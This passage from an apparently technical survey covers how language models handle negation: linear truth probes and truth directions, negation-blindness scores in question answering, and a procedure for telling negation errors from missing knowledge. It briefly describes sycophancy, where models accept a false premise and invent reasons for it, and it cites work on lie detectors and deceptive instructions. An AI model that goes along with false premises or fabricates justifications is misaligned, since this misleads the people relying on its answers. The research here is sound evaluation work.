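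Association mostly explains which false answer a model gives. Researchers explain why it gives a false answer at all by pointing to facts missing from the training data, unreliable signals of what the model doesn't know, and incentives to guess. The common-cause argument therefore fits associated hallucinations far better than fabrications, because associated hallucinations involve a strong stored link, as a repeated "Madrid" does.

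## Whether models represent truth apart from wording

When a model repeats "Madrid", it may be unable to check the answer, or it may simply not do so. Some critics think language models in general lack this ability. Murray Shanahan argued in 2022 that a bare language model has no notion of truth or falsehood and only models which words are likely to follow others. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) reject that argument in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*. They reply that keeping track of what is true could help a model predict text, so whether models do it is an empirical question. However, their own experiments gave the critics some support.

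### How to train a truth probe

Researchers start with statements labelled true or false, such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Paris is in Australia". They feed each one to the model and save the activations from one layer at the end of the sentence, usually at the full stop, where attention can bring together information from all the earlier words. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, then subtract the average activations and fit a linear probe:

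P(true) = 1 / (1 + e^(−w·h))

The probe labels a statement true if w·h is positive and false if it is negative, where h is the centred list of activations and w is a list of weights learned by training the probe. Researchers call w a truth direction because it is a direction in the space of activations. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, mostly use a simpler method, the mass-mean probe, which sets w to the average activations for true statements minus the average for false ones.

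A probe could create the pattern it appears to detect. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* by replacing the weights of Llama 3.1 8B with random numbers. On statements about animals, four kinds of probe then scored an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.58, little better than guessing, compared with a perfect 1.0 with the real weights. The pattern therefore comes from the model's training, but it may represent something other than truth.

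### Why "not" is the decisive test

Affirmative statements are nearly always true when their terms are associated and false when they aren't. For example, "Paris" is associated with "France", and "Paris is in France" is true. A probe could therefore score almost perfectly on affirmative statements by detecting only the association.

Negation distinguishes probes that track truth from probes that track association between words. When "not" is added to "The city of Paris is in France", a probe that tracks truth has to change its classification, but one that tracks association will keep it because "Paris" and "France" are still associated. The association probe will therefore get nearly all the negated statements wrong, so accuracy close to zero on them is a stronger sign of association than accuracy of 50 percent.

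The model's word probabilities do not track truth independently of wording. Marks and Tegmark measured the correlation between whether a statement was true and the probability Llama 2 70B gave to its text. For statements about cities, the correlation was 0.85 when they were affirmative and −0.63 when they were negated. For Spanish–English translations, it was 0.95 and −0.89. The negative correlations mean that the model tended to give false negated statements a higher probability than true ones. For example, after "The city of Paris is not in", the country with the highest probability was France.

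### Probes that fail on negated statements

Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt a probe by Azaria and Mitchell, a small neural network that had classified affirmative statements well. They trained it on three late layers of LLaMA 30B and tested it on topics left out of training. Its accuracy was 81–83 percent on scientific facts but 37–41 percent on negated versions of such facts. For statements about companies, accuracy fell from 72–77 percent to 43–56 percent with negation.

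These scores are poor, but they differ from what pure association would give. A probe that labeled every negated fact the same way as its affirmative version would have been right about 18 percent of the time. The probes seem to have picked up a mixture of features.

Adding negated examples helped only a little. Levinstein and Herrmann trained new probes on 550 negated statements about companies and all the affirmative statements, including the affirmative versions of the test items. Accuracy on negated facts rose to between 53 and 60 percent.

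They also tried contrast-consistent search, a method that needs no labels. It gives the probe a statement and its negation, and penalises the scores p⁺ and p⁻ by

(1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term requires the scores for a statement and its negation to add up to 1, and the second pushes one of them towards 0. A truth probe would meet both requirements, but so would a probe that detects the word "not". The trained probe mostly detected negation. In the last layer, it gave affirmative statements an average score of 0.97 and negated ones 0.04, and its accuracy was 55 percent. Logical consistency alone cannot pick out truth, because many other properties are just as consistent.

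### Training on statements and their opposites

Marks and Tegmark suspected that the problem lay in the probes' training data. They wrote simpler, less ambiguous statements and paired each set with its opposite, such as "in" with "not in" and "larger than" with "smaller than". Association predicts truth in the affirmative set but falsehood in the negated set, so it no longer helps a probe trained on both, which has to use a feature that predicts truth in both.

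In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) later compared their results with those of classifiers that saw only the wording of the statements and used no language model. The figures are accuracy percentages, and guessing would give 50.

| Trained on | Tested on | Wording only | Llama 2 13B probe | Llama 2 70B probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative cities | Negated cities | 35 | 75 | 37 |
| Affirmative and negated cities | Negated translations | 50 | 96 | 99 |
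| "Larger than" | "Smaller than" | 0 | 7 | 55 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Affirmative translations | 49 | 97 | 97 |

When trained only on affirmative statements about cities, the 70B probe did about as badly on negated ones as a classifier that used only the wording. That baseline is imprecise, since another wording-only classifier scored 47 percent. When the training data also included negated statements about cities, the probes were almost perfect on negated statements about translations, a topic absent from their training data, where the wording was useless. This is strong evidence that the probes detect something more general than which names go together.

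The problem also occurs in number comparisons that don't use the word "not". In the 13B model, a probe trained on "larger than" statements misclassified nearly every "smaller than" statement.

Marks and Tegmark also found that the pattern changed across layers in the 13B model. In early layers, the direction separating true from false statements reversed when the statements contained "not". In the layers that followed, the directions for statements with and without "not" were at right angles, and in later layers they lined up. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the model first computes something like "close association" and later something closer to truth.

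### Two directions instead of one

The success of mixed training left open whether models have one truth direction or separate ones for affirmative and negated statements. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, proposed a different division. They found that the activations a of a statement are approximately

a = μ + τ t_G + τ p t_P

where μ is the average for the topic, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The general truth direction, t_G, points from false to true in both kinds of statement. The polarity-sensitive direction, t_P, points from false to true in affirmative statements and from true to false in negated ones.

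| Statement | τ | p | Along t_G (τ) | Along t_P (τ × p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The city of Paris is in France. | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| The city of Paris is not in France. | −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |

Adding "not" reverses the statement's position along t_G and leaves its position along t_P unchanged. If "Australia" replaced "France", the value along t_P would be −1 with or without "not". On these statements, t_P therefore tracks whether the city and country match, regardless of whether the sentence is true. This value could come from word association, or equally from accurate recall of where Paris is, before "not" takes effect.

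The equation also explains why a probe trained only on affirmative statements can fail. In those statements p is always +1, so true and false differ along t_G + t_P, and a mass-mean probe will learn that sum. Its score for "The city of Paris is not in France" is

(−t_G + t_P) · (t_G + t_P) = |t_P|² − |t_G|²

The statement is false, so the score should be negative. It will be negative only if the general component is the larger of the two.

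Bürger and colleagues tested the idea on layer 12 of Llama 3 8B with six topics, leaving out one topic at a time. The general direction classified both affirmative and negated statements well, while the polarity-sensitive direction was accurate on affirmative statements and nearly always wrong on negated ones. Their full classifier, which uses the general direction, was right 94 percent of the time on new topics. Logistic regression trained on the same mixture of statements did equally well on new topics, so the two-direction account is more useful as an explanation than as a way to improve detection of simple falsehoods. On statements joined by "and" or "or", which neither method had trained on, the full classifier was right 75 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent for logistic regression.

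The general direction also appears in a larger, newer model. *Social Priors* (2026) estimated it in layer 49 of Qwen3-32B and reports an AUROC of 1.0 both within affirmative statements and within negated ones. On 200 other statements, the median AUROC across 15 fine-tuned versions of the model was 0.96. But at a threshold that mislabelled 1 percent of false statements as true, the probe labelled only half of the true ones correctly.

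### Is it the model or the layer?

Bao and colleagues questioned whether the probes caused the earlier failures. They trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. They counted a topic as a success if the AUROC exceeded 0.5, a lenient standard.

| Model | Topics on which the probes carried over to negation |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B (base and chat) | 0 of 6 |
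| Llama 2 13B (base and chat) | 4 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (base and instruct) | 4 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 6 of 6 |

The choice of probe hardly mattered from the 13B chat model upwards. Bao and colleagues conclude that more capable models represent truth more consistently across negation, and that weaker models lack a consistent truth direction for any probe to find.

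But they examined only one layer in each model, and Poulis and colleagues found that the choice of layer matters a great deal. Their probes were trained on affirmative statements about cities, one at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. From layer 4 onward, the probes were almost perfect on new affirmative statements. On negated statements, the probes in layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC close to zero, so they ranked false statements above true ones almost every time. The probes in the middle layers worked well on both kinds of statement, although they too were trained only on affirmative ones.

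They also measured the share of the truth-related variation in the activations that lay along each of Bürger and colleagues' two directions. If the directions are at right angles, these shares are proportional to the squared lengths in the formula above, which gives a rough prediction for "The city of Paris is not in France".

| Layer | Share along t_G | Share along t_P | Predicted score | Predicted verdict |
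|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | about 0.10 | about 0.38 | +0.28 | "True", which is wrong |
| 12 | about 0.33 | about 0.33 | 0 | None |
| 16 | the larger share | the smaller share | negative | "False", which is right |

The probe results match the prediction. Layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, is where the two directions are equally strong. Poulis and colleagues therefore regard the two-direction pattern as a stage in the computation, not a fixed property of how models represent truth.

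This complicates the comparison between models. Bao and colleagues also used layer 12 for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, where a probe trained on affirmative statements would barely separate true negated statements from false ones. The failures on two topics may be due more to the choice of layer than to the model. A larger model might represent truth more consistently, or it might reach the general direction at an earlier relative depth.

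The choice of layer doesn't explain every failure, though. Levinstein and Herrmann's probes failed on the last layers of LLaMA 30B, where by this account they should have worked. The model was older and the statements were messier than those used later, and either could have caused the failure. Nobody has yet run the same clean statements through every layer of both the old and the new models.

Even the inverted probes show that the activations contain information about truth. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a study of deceptive instructions, warns that a score below chance does not by itself show that a model no longer represents the truth. Reversing the labels turns an AUROC near zero into a nearly perfect one. In the early layers of Llama 3.1 8B, the activations separate true negated statements from false ones very well, but in the opposite direction from affirmative statements.

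### What else the probes might track

Passing the negation test rules out simple association, but not every property that resembles truth. Levinstein and Herrmann list properties that would have produced the same results in their data, such as "true and commonly believed" or "accepted by the scientific community". Marks and Tegmark accept that their simple, uncontroversial statements cannot separate truth from such properties. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) adds that truth probes may track coherence or likelihood, although likelihood alone is hard to reconcile with the negated statements for which text probability and truth diverge.

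The truth direction also shifts with the surrounding text. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it, the new truth direction for simple facts was almost at right angles to the old one. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) also describes truth directions as sensitive to context, and notes that probes may find truth from a point of view other than the model's.

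Probes also work less well on harder statements. A probe trained on single facts about cities still worked on two facts joined by "and", but it did much worse on statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. Even a probe trained on those statements reached an AUROC of only about 0.82. Performance fell as soon as the list grew from two cities to three, when it was no longer enough to check whether both cities were in the country. The evidence that models represent truth is good for simple facts, with or without a "not", but weak for statements that require counting.

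### Encoding truth and using it

A probe can be accurate even if the model doesn't use the information the probe reads. Levinstein and Herrmann compare the probe to an investor whose uncle is always wrong about stock prices. The investor can make accurate forecasts by reversing the uncle's tips, but the uncle doesn't believe those forecasts or trade on them.

According to Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, an internal state represents something if it carries information about it, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour, and the state helps cause that behaviour. Probe accuracy establishes only that the state carries the information.

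Marks and Tegmark tested the causal part by shifting activations along a truth direction. They showed Llama 2 two translations labelled TRUE or FALSE and asked it to label a third. With D as the probability of TRUE minus the probability of FALSE, they measured the effect on false statements as

effect = (D after the shift − D for false statements) / (D for true statements − D for false statements)

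An effect of 1 means that the model now labels false statements TRUE as confidently as it labels true ones. The mass-mean direction from affirmative and negated statements about cities had an effect of 0.85 in the 13B model and 0.81 in the 70B model. In the 13B model, the logistic regression direction had an effect of only 0.33, although the two probes classified the translations about equally well. So probes with similar accuracy can differ greatly in how much their directions influence the output.

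These results show that something along the mass-mean direction affects the model's verdicts. However, a direction trained to separate likely from unlikely text, without regard to truth, also had an effect of 0.70 in the 13B model. All the translations were affirmative, so the experiment does not show that the model uses the mass-mean direction to handle "not".

The middle layers of Llama 3.1 8B separate true negated statements from false ones, but the model can fail to use this distinction when it answers. When Yoon and colleagues negated the question, the model usually repeated its original answer. One reason may be late attention heads that favour associated words, which Zhou and colleagues found in the same family of models.

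Another explanation may be timing. The probe reads the activations after the model has processed a complete statement, such as "Madrid is not the capital of Spain". When the model answers "What is not the capital of Spain?", it has to choose the first word of its answer before any such statement exists. Being able to judge a finished statement would help only if the model first wrote a candidate answer and then checked it. None of the probe experiments tested this.

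### Statements supplied and answers produced

Nearly all of these probes classify statements written by researchers. Classifying a model's own answers is a different task. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) compared the two on older models. They asked GPT-2 XL and GPT-J questions such as "Is Sting a police officer?" and trained probes to classify question–answer pairs as correct or incorrect.

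For GPT-J, the probe was right more often than the model's output on all three question sets, by 71.0 to 50.4 percent on one and by 62.5 to 61.8 percent on another. If the model regularly represented the right answer but gave a wrong one, the probe should often be confidently right when the output is confidently wrong. Liu and colleagues found a significant number of such cases on only one of the three sets. Usually the probe or the output was uncertain, and much of the probe's advantage came from better calibrated confidence. The output did better than the probe on some questions, and averaging their predictions improved accuracy in four of six tests. These models are small by current standards, but the result is a reason not to treat every disagreement between probe and output as a case of the model failing to use what it knows.

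Bao and colleagues are more optimistic. They trained probes on plain statements and report that the probes also worked on multiple-choice questions and on answers that Llama 3.1 8B generated itself. Poulis and colleagues describe that transfer as weaker than transfer to logical combinations of statements.

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) found that a probe trained on plain factual statements can perform poorly on chat formats. *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (Ichmoukhamedov and Martens, 2025) found good transfer between short conversations that end on a lie but poor transfer to longer ones. The chat format itself does not always cause the problem. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, a probe tested on ordinary true and false statements in a chat template still reached an AUROC of 0.92 in Llama 3.3 70B and 0.99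 in Qwen 3 8B.

The choice of statements matters most for the common-cause argument. Marks and Tegmark used facts that their models were very likely to know, so the probes show that a model can represent whether a sentence, even one containing "not", agrees with what it has stored. A model would need this check to reject "Madrid". The check would not help with "Brenda Johnston was born in Portland" if the model has stored no birthplace for her, and it might accept "Obama was born in Chicago", since detectors that read activations have trouble telling associated hallucinations from correct answers.

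## Telling a negation error from missing knowledge in question answering

Most evaluations use only a model's answers, not the activations that truth probes use. As the earlier Canberra example showed, a model may answer a negated question wrongly because it missed the "not" or because it lacks the fact, and marking the answer wrong doesn't identify which.

### Negation tasks scored as hallucination

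In *Investigating and Addressing Hallucinations of LLMs in Tasks Involving Negation*, Varshney, Raj and colleagues (2024) tested three open 13-billion-parameter models (LLaMA-2-chat, Vicuna-v1.5 and Orca-2) on four kinds of task involving negation. They counted false responses of every kind as hallucinations.

| Task | Example | Error rate across the models |
|---|---|---|
| Complete a false statement | "Saturn is not the second largest planet in our solar system because" | 53–78% of responses |
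| Write a true sentence from keywords | African Renaissance Monument, Senegal, tallest statue, not | 72–73% of responses |
| Choose every option that fits | Countries that have not hosted the Winter Olympics | 26–46% of options |
| Write true facts containing a negation | Five facts about Marie Curie | 59–72% of facts |

In the first task, missing knowledge explains very few of the errors, because LLaMA-2 completed nearly all the un-negated versions correctly. But most of the errors are probably not negation errors either. In a typical response, the model accepted the "not" and made up a reason for it, saying that Saturn "is actually the sixth largest planet". If it had ignored the "not", it would have explained why Saturn *is* the second largest planet. The human raters would probably have called that explanation only a partial hallucination, their category for responses that missed the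 false premise but included correct information.

Varshney and colleagues attribute these errors to sycophancy, the tendency to go along with what the user seems to believe. Models make similar errors on prompts without the word "not". In an example from *Whispers that Shake Foundations* (2024), models correctly date Einstein's Nobel Prize to 1921 when asked directly, but repeat 1920 when the question assumes that date.

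The keyword task has a similar problem. "The African Renaissance Monument is not the tallest statue in Africa" is false, but the "not" in it has its normal meaning. A true sentence was possible, such as "The African Renaissance Monument is not the tallest statue in the world." The researchers didn't test the same keywords without "not", so the models may simply not have known how tall the monument is.

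The multiple-choice score was the share of options the model handled correctly, either by choosing a right one or by leaving out a wrong one. A model that knew every host country but ignored the "not" would choose exactly the wrong countries and score zero. The three models scored 54 to 74 percent, which is too high for models that usually ignored the "not". Those scores could come from occasionally missing the "not", gaps in knowledge or both.

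The fourth task gives the best evidence that negation itself adds errors. Without a negation, 26 percent of the facts from LLaMA-2, 26 percent from Vicuna and 42 percent from Orca-2 were false. With a negation, the figures were 59, 72 and 60 percent. Even here, the two conditions require different knowledge. A model asked for any five facts about Marie Curie can choose the most famous ones, but to give a negative fact it must know something she did not do.

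### Asking both forms of the question

One way to tell a negation error from missing knowledge is to ask the original question as well as the negated one. Zhang, Yasunaga and colleagues (2023) did this in *Beyond Positive Scaling*, testing models from the GPT-3 period on two-option questions such as "Child does not want?", with "love" and "marriage" as the options. They argued that to answer a negated question, a model must both know the answer to the original and be able to tell the two questions apart.

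A simplified version of their account shows why accuracy on negated questions alone is so misleading. Let p be the probability that a model gets the original right and q the probability that it switches its answer under negation. If the two are independent,

accuracy on negated questions = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

Suppose a model switches its answer only 20 percent of the time when a question is negated. If its accuracy on the original questions improves from 60 to 90 percent, its accuracy on the negated ones falls from 44 to 26 percent, because it usually repeats its original answer, and a correct original answer is wrong for the negated question. Zhang and colleagues found that knowledge of the answers rose steadily with model size, while the ability to distinguish original from negated questions stayed low and then rose quickly. Accuracy on negated questions could therefore get worse as models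 grew and later recover.

Kim, Koo and Lim (2025), in *Semantic Inversion, Identical Replies*, scored each question together with its negated version. They took questions from TriviaQA, which pairs trivia questions with web pages that contain the answers, and gave the model the relevant page each time. One page says that Jimi Hendrix set his guitar on fire at the Monterey Pop Festival in 1967. Mistral 7B answered "Jimi Hendrix" both when asked who did this and when asked who did not.

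The researchers put every question in four formats:

| Format | Original question | Negated question |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | Did Jimi Hendrix set fire to his guitar? | Did {not Jimi Hendrix} set fire to his guitar? |
| Multiple choice | Who set fire to his guitar? (four options) | Who did not set fire to his guitar? (the same options) |
| Fill in the blank | ___ set fire to his guitar. | ___ did not set fire to his guitar. |
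| Free answer | Who set fire to his guitar? | Who did not set fire to his guitar? |

The negated yes/no question is deliberately worded oddly because English speakers may well answer "yes" to both "Is Beijing the capital of China?" and "Isn't Beijing the capital of China?", which would have made results from an ordinary "isn't" question impossible to interpret. The prompt explained that "{not X}" means someone or something other than X.

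The negation blindness score, or BLD, is then

BLD = |V_pos ∩ V_neg| / |Q|

Q is the set of all questions. V_pos contains those for which the model's response to the original question matches the correct answer, and V_neg contains those for which its response to the negated question matches that same answer. BLD is therefore the share of all questions on which the model gets the original right and then repeats itself. In percent, the scores were:

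| Model | Yes/no | Multiple choice | Fill in the blank | Free answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 30.9 | 36.0 | 49.2 | 43.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.5 | 67.7 | 49.2 | 34.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 31.7 | 67.1 | 42.7 | 27.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 49.7 | 34.0 | 53.4 | 26.1 |

The question format matters about as much as the model. Llama's score roughly doubled when it chose from options instead of answering freely, while Claude did best on free answers and worst at filling in the blank. A figure for how often a model ignores "not" therefore doesn't mean much unless the format is reported with it.

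The multiple-choice results are the clearest sign that the errors come from negation. Three of the four options are right answers to "Who did not set fire to his guitar?", so a model guessing at random would be right 75 percent of the time. All four models did worse than that, with Llama right only 31 percent of the time and Mistral 33 percent. Missing knowledge can't explain scores this far below chance, so the models must have favored the one option that the question ruled out.

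Each question came with a page that contained the answer, so these are not tests of recall. A wrong answer to an original question shows that the model failed to use the page, whether or not it had stored the fact.

### Size, popularity and longer reasoning

Larger models had lower BLD scores. On the multiple-choice questions, BLD fell by 37 points from the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 to the 405-billion version. The drop was smaller for free answers in the Qwen2.5 family, from 47.5 at 3 billion parameters to 38.2 at 72 billion.

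BLD was also higher for popular answers, as measured by views of their Wikipedia pages. The largest difference between the least and most popular quarters was 31 points, for Llama 3.1. The formula alone would produce some increase, but probably not all 31 points. A model that gets more originals right has more chances to repeat itself, but Llama got 85 to 95 percent of all the originals right, depending on the format, which leaves little room for this effect. The result agrees with Yoon and colleagues' finding that confident answers are the hardest to change.

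The largest improvement came from longer reasoning. Kim and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B further on 1,000 examples of extended reasoning, and its BLD on free answers fell from 46.91 to 17.42. Its accuracy on the original questions hardly changed (88.8 percent before and 86.0 after), so the drop in BLD did not come from getting more of those questions wrong. In one trace, the model first identifies Roy Keane as having been sent off in a football match, then returns to the question, which is about who was *not* sent off, and names another player. The truth-probe experiments did not test this kind of check on a candidate answer the model has already written out.

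Shorter reasoning gave mixed results. Asking Claude 3.5 Haiku to think step by step cut its fill-in-the-blank score from 53.4 to 25.8, but the same instruction raised ChatGPT's yes/no score from 30.9 to 35.4. In another example, ChatGPT correctly restates in its second step that the actress in question did not win a certain Oscar, but in its third step it answers "Ingrid Bergman", who did win it. Writing out the negation evidently doesn't ensure that the model uses it in the next step.

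### Why missing knowledge lowers BLD

Kim and colleagues introduced BLD to separate negation errors from failures on the original question. BLD excludes those failures from the numerator but not from the denominator, so a model that gets every original question wrong has a BLD of zero, the best possible score.

The yes/no results show how this can affect a ranking. ChatGPT got 75.84 percent of the originals right and had a BLD of 30.90. Dividing the second figure by the first gives the share of its correct answers that it went on to repeat:

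30.90 / 75.84 ≈ 41 percent

For Mistral, the same division gives 31.74 / 91.01, or about 35 percent.

| Model (yes/no questions) | Originals correct (%) | BLD (%) | Correct answers repeated (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 75.84 | 30.90 | 41 |
| Mistral 7B | 91.01 | 31.74 | 35 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.55 | 38.48 | 46 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 90.17 | 49.72 | 55 |

The last column is calculated from the published table, and the researchers don't report it themselves. Ranking the models by this column swaps the top two and leaves the other two in place. Kim and colleagues describe ChatGPT as having the least negation blindness on this task despite its lower accuracy, but the lower accuracy partly explains that result.

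The order of the top two models is uncertain in both rankings. The published percentages are all consistent with a set of 356 questions. If the set was that size, ChatGPT and Mistral differ by only three questions on BLD. The six-point gap in the last column could also be due to chance.

The problem would be worse on harder questions. The last column is 100 minus the answer change rate that Yoon and colleagues use. Gemma 3 4B repeated 61 percent of its correct answers and Claude Sonnet 5 repeated 40 percent. Yet from their averages, BLD would be roughly 20 percent for Gemma and 22 percent for Claude, which makes the small Gemma model look slightly better.

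The yes/no figures also show how often a wrong answer to a negated question may come from misreading the page. If every response was either "yes" or "no", ChatGPT must have answered "no" to the original and "yes" to the negated version on 12 percent of the questions. Both answers are wrong, but they are consistent with each other. A model that misread the page and concluded that somebody else burned the guitar would give this pair, though a model that guessed might too. Accuracy on negated questions counts these cases as negation errors, and they make up more than a quarter of ChatGPT's errors on the negated form. For the other three models the share is much smaller.

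### Too many right answers

"What is the capital of Spain?" has one right answer, but negating the question gives it an endless number. Lisbon and Barcelona are both correct answers to "What is not the capital of Spain?", and strictly speaking so are things that aren't cities, so someone has to decide which answers to accept.

Kim and colleagues accept nearly any answer to a negated question. Another language model, GPT-4o mini, compares each response with the answer to the original question, and the response passes if the two don't match. If a model is asked who did not set fire to his guitar at Monterey and gives an invented name, it passes. A model could therefore lower its BLD by fabricating names, which is awkward for a test meant to separate negation errors from other kinds of error.

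The rule has the advantage that the judge only has to compare two short answers. *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models* reports that language models have trouble judging whether whole negated statements are true.

Yoon and colleagues are stricter and don't accept a second correct answer to the original question as an answer to its negation. If the original asks for an official language of Switzerland and the model says "German", then "French" doesn't count as a correct answer to the negated question. Zhou and colleagues, who avoid open answers, repeated their test with several right and wrong words per prompt instead of one of each. Accuracy on negated prompts rose by only about 4 points for Llama 3.1 and 7 for Qwen2.5, so the low scores weren't due to the particular words they first chose.

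### Does the model take "not" for a slip?

People rarely ask "What is not the capital of Spain?", so someone who received this question by text message might assume the sender had made a mistake and reply "Madrid". If a model answers "Madrid" for the same reason, it has processed the "not" but reasonably treated it as a mistake.

This objection extends an argument that Gubelmann and Handschuh (2022), in *Context Matters*, made about statements. Earlier researchers had treated "Birds cannot fly" as a clear error when BERT completed the sentence that way. Gubelmann and Handschuh reply that people do say this, for example while watching an ostrich or in a sarcastic remark, and that an isolated sentence doesn't tell the model which situation to assume. They built short texts that supply the situation, such as:

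"Jessica is a printer who doesn't like to draw. However, she does like to ___."

Recognizing that "draw" is wrong here requires no knowledge about Jessica or printers. A version of RoBERTa-large with further training repeated the excluded verb only about 8 percent of the time, versus about 52 percent in similar texts without a negation, where repeating the verb is fine. This is strong evidence that the model was sensitive to the "n't".

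Context did not remove the problem entirely, though. A BERT-large model with further training repeated the excluded verb almost 40 percent of the time when it was the verb the model ranked most likely for that person, compared with about 2 percent when the verb was much less likely. Strong predictions seem to persist despite negation, even when the situation is clear. *The Self-Contained Negation Test Set* (2024) built on this method and concluded, less optimistically, that such models still have many limitations with negation and that only highly controlled tests can settle the question.

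Current models may sometimes ignore a "not" because they take it for a typing error, but this explanation fits some questions much better than others. *Semantic Inversion, Identical Replies* includes the negated question "Which team did not win the first 'Super Bowl'?" Only two teams played, so this is a natural way to ask for the loser, and the losers, the Kansas City Chiefs, were among the options. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral still chose the winners, the Green Bay Packers. One question can't show how common such failures are, but it's hard to see why a model would take this "not" for a typing error.

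Kim and colleagues also point to the reasoning traces, in which the further trained model treats the "not" as deliberate. This is weaker evidence, because a model trained to reason at length may read the question differently than the original model does. A more direct test would be to tell the model that the "not" is deliberate and count the repeated answers that remain.

### A habit of saying yes

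In the yes/no format, the right answer is "yes" to every original question and "no" to every negated one. A model that always answered "yes" would get all the originals right and have a BLD of 100 percent, while one that always answered "no" would score zero, even though neither had processed the "not".

Across both forms, half the correct answers are "yes", but Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "yes" 71 percent of the time (again calculated from the published table). It may tend to agree, or it may be ignoring the "not". The test can't distinguish between these explanations because both produce the same pairs of answers.

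Not all models lean towards "yes". Catalán Gris and Gerdes, in *On the difficulty of producing good linguistic lies*, asked GPT-5.2 to judge 235 true claims from linguistics articles and the same number of false ones. It rejected about 90 percent of the false claims but also about 48 percent of the true ones. A model with this tendency would get many of the negated yes/no questions right just because it favours "no".

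Adding pairs with the answers reversed fixes this. The page about Hendrix also mentions Gary Golio, who wrote a children's book about him. The right answer to "Did Gary Golio set fire to his guitar?" is "no", and the right answer to the version with "{not Gary Golio}" is "yes". A model that always agrees will say "yes" to both, while a model that knows the facts but ignores the "not" will say "no" to both.

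### Getting the negation wrong in other ways

Counting repeated answers doesn't reveal errors of scope. So, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Thunder-NUBench*, test for these with a benchmark that requires almost no knowledge of the world. The model sees a sentence and has to pick its negation from four options. The three wrong options differ in kind:

- A local negation puts the "not" in only part of the sentence. For "He submitted the report and attended the meeting", this could be "He submitted the report and did not attend the meeting".
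- A contradiction can't be true together with the original but is not its exact opposite. "She was born in Italy" contradicts "She was born in France", but both are false if she was born in Spain.
- A paraphrase means the same as the original.

The correct option for the first example would be that he did not submit the report *or* did not attend the meeting. A model that picks the local negation has probably responded to a "not" without accounting for how much of the sentence it covers. One that picks the paraphrase has failed to reverse the meaning, and one that picks the contradiction has treated an incompatible claim as the negation. The wrong option a model picks therefore gives information about its error that a wrong answer to an open question would not.

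This precision depends on strict definitions. So and colleagues count "dead" as the negation of "alive", but count "unhappy" only as a contradiction of "happy", since a person can be neither. They also follow formal logic for conditionals, so the negation of "If it rains, the match stops" is "It rains and the match does not stop". Many English speakers would find that an odd way to deny the claim, and a model could lose marks for agreeing with them. The task also differs from question answering, since a model might recognise the negation of a sentence about Madrid and still repeat "Madrid" when it has to produce its own answer.

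### A procedure for sorting the errors

Several of these studies include part of a better test, but none combines all the parts. The following procedure has four steps.

1. Ask the original question several times. Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, take the model's most probable answer and five random samples. If all six are right, they treat the fact as known, and if none is right, they treat it as missing. They leave out the cases in between.
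2. Ask the negated question, preferably with a fixed list of real candidates so that an invented name can't pass.
3. State the fact in the prompt, for example "Canberra is the capital of Australia", and ask both forms again.
4. Allow the model to abstain. Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, first let the model refuse and then require an answer to each question it refused. The second round shows whether it would have been wrong.

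The first three steps give the following patterns, with Australia as the example:

| Original question, asked several times | Negated question | After stating the fact | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Canberra" each time | "Canberra" | "Canberra" to both forms | Negation error |
| "Canberra" each time | An invented city | "Canberra", then an invented city | The model applied the "not" but fabricated a replacement |
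| "Sydney" each time | Any other city | Both forms right | Wrong stored fact |
| "Sydney" each time | "Sydney", right by accident | "Canberra" to both forms | Wrong stored fact and a negation error |
| Various wrong cities | Various cities | Both forms right | Missing knowledge |
| Various wrong cities | Various cities | "Canberra" to both forms | Missing knowledge and a negation error |

The third step shows that the success in the fourth row was accidental. Once the prompt states the right capital, the model gives the same answer to both forms, which reveals the negation error.

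A model may also know the capital, wrongly give it as the answer to a negated question, and stop doing so once the prompt states the capital. This is still a negation error, because the model already knew the fact. Stating the capital may have helped by giving the model an explicit word to exclude, much as "amphibian" does in the prompts that Zhou and colleagues used.

Abstention matters most in the last two rows. If the model says it doesn't know when allowed to, its earlier guesses were partly a product of the test, but if it still names a city, it is fabricating. Early tests could not make this distinction because their format gave the model no way to admit ignorance, as Kassner and Schütze noted of their own test. The prompts in *Semantic Inversion, Identical Replies* don't offer one either. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) makes the related point that accuracy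 alone does not distinguish a confident error from a suitably hesitant one.

A model that abstains only on the negated form needs separate treatment. Its response may be a request to confirm that the "not" is intended, which is a reasonable reply to a strange question rather than a negation error or a sign of missing knowledge.

Simhi and colleagues found that, after prompt changes unrelated to negation, models gave wrong answers to 4 to 24 percent of the questions they had seemed to know. For example, when instructed to be factual and precise, Llama 3.1 8B changed its answer for the national animal of Greenland from the polar bear to the Arctic fox. In a negation test, this instability looks like success, because the model has stopped giving the original answer. Researchers should therefore also reword the original question without negating it and record how often the answer changes.

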